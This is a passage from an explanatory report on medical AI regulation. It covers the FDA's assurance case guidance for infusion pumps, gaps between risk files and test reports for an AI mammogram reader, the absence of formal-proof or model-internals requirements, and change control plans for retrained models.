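The FDA's 2014 guidance recommended that manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body, submit an assurance case. Between 2005 and 2009, the agency had received about 56,000 reports of problems with the pumps, including deaths.

MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an opinion piece by an engineer who prepared such a case in 2017, argues that AI devices need the same approach. The engineer doubted that the case would add anything to the existing design documents, risk files and test reports, but writing it during development changed the engineer's mind because it brought together evidence about the software, its users and the clinical setting.

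The engineer's first reaction may help explain why assurance cases did not become general practice. Manufacturers already have to produce a risk management file under ISO 14971, and an assurance case can look like the same work in another format. The FDA introduced its recommendation to deal with a particular run of failures, and the 510(k) route relies on comparison with an older device. Reviewers would need time and training to challenge a long argument, and there is still little evidence that assurance cases reduce harm.

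Even so, separate files can leave gaps. For the mammogram reader, a risk file might list "radiologist reviews the image" as a safeguard, while the test report shows only how accurate the software is alone. Both documents could be correct even if no one had tested whether radiologists catch the software's errors. An assurance case would have to state the assumption that they do and give evidence for it. The new UN rules for automated vehicles require a safety case, so carmakers will have to state and support such assumptions, which medical device makers often do not do.

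### Formal proofs and evidence from inside the model

None of the medical rules, standards or proposals described here requires a formal proof about a neural network or evidence about its internal computations. The closest provisions are in the FDA's draft guidance, which recommends describing a model's structure and training, and the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. A manufacturer could meet both without knowing which features of a mammogram determine the model's score.

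The ten elements in the FDA's proposed benchmarks also test what the finished device does, not the model's internals. This matches Konrad and colleagues' argument that approval should rest on outside checks. Manufacturers may still submit evidence about the internals, or proofs, to support a claim in the risk file, such as that the sepsis model never changes a dose abruptly.

Change control plans may be a more practical place to set safety requirements. If an audit found that an early version of the mammogram reader relied on a hospital's printed marker, the plan could require every retrained version to give an image the same score whether or not the marker is painted out.
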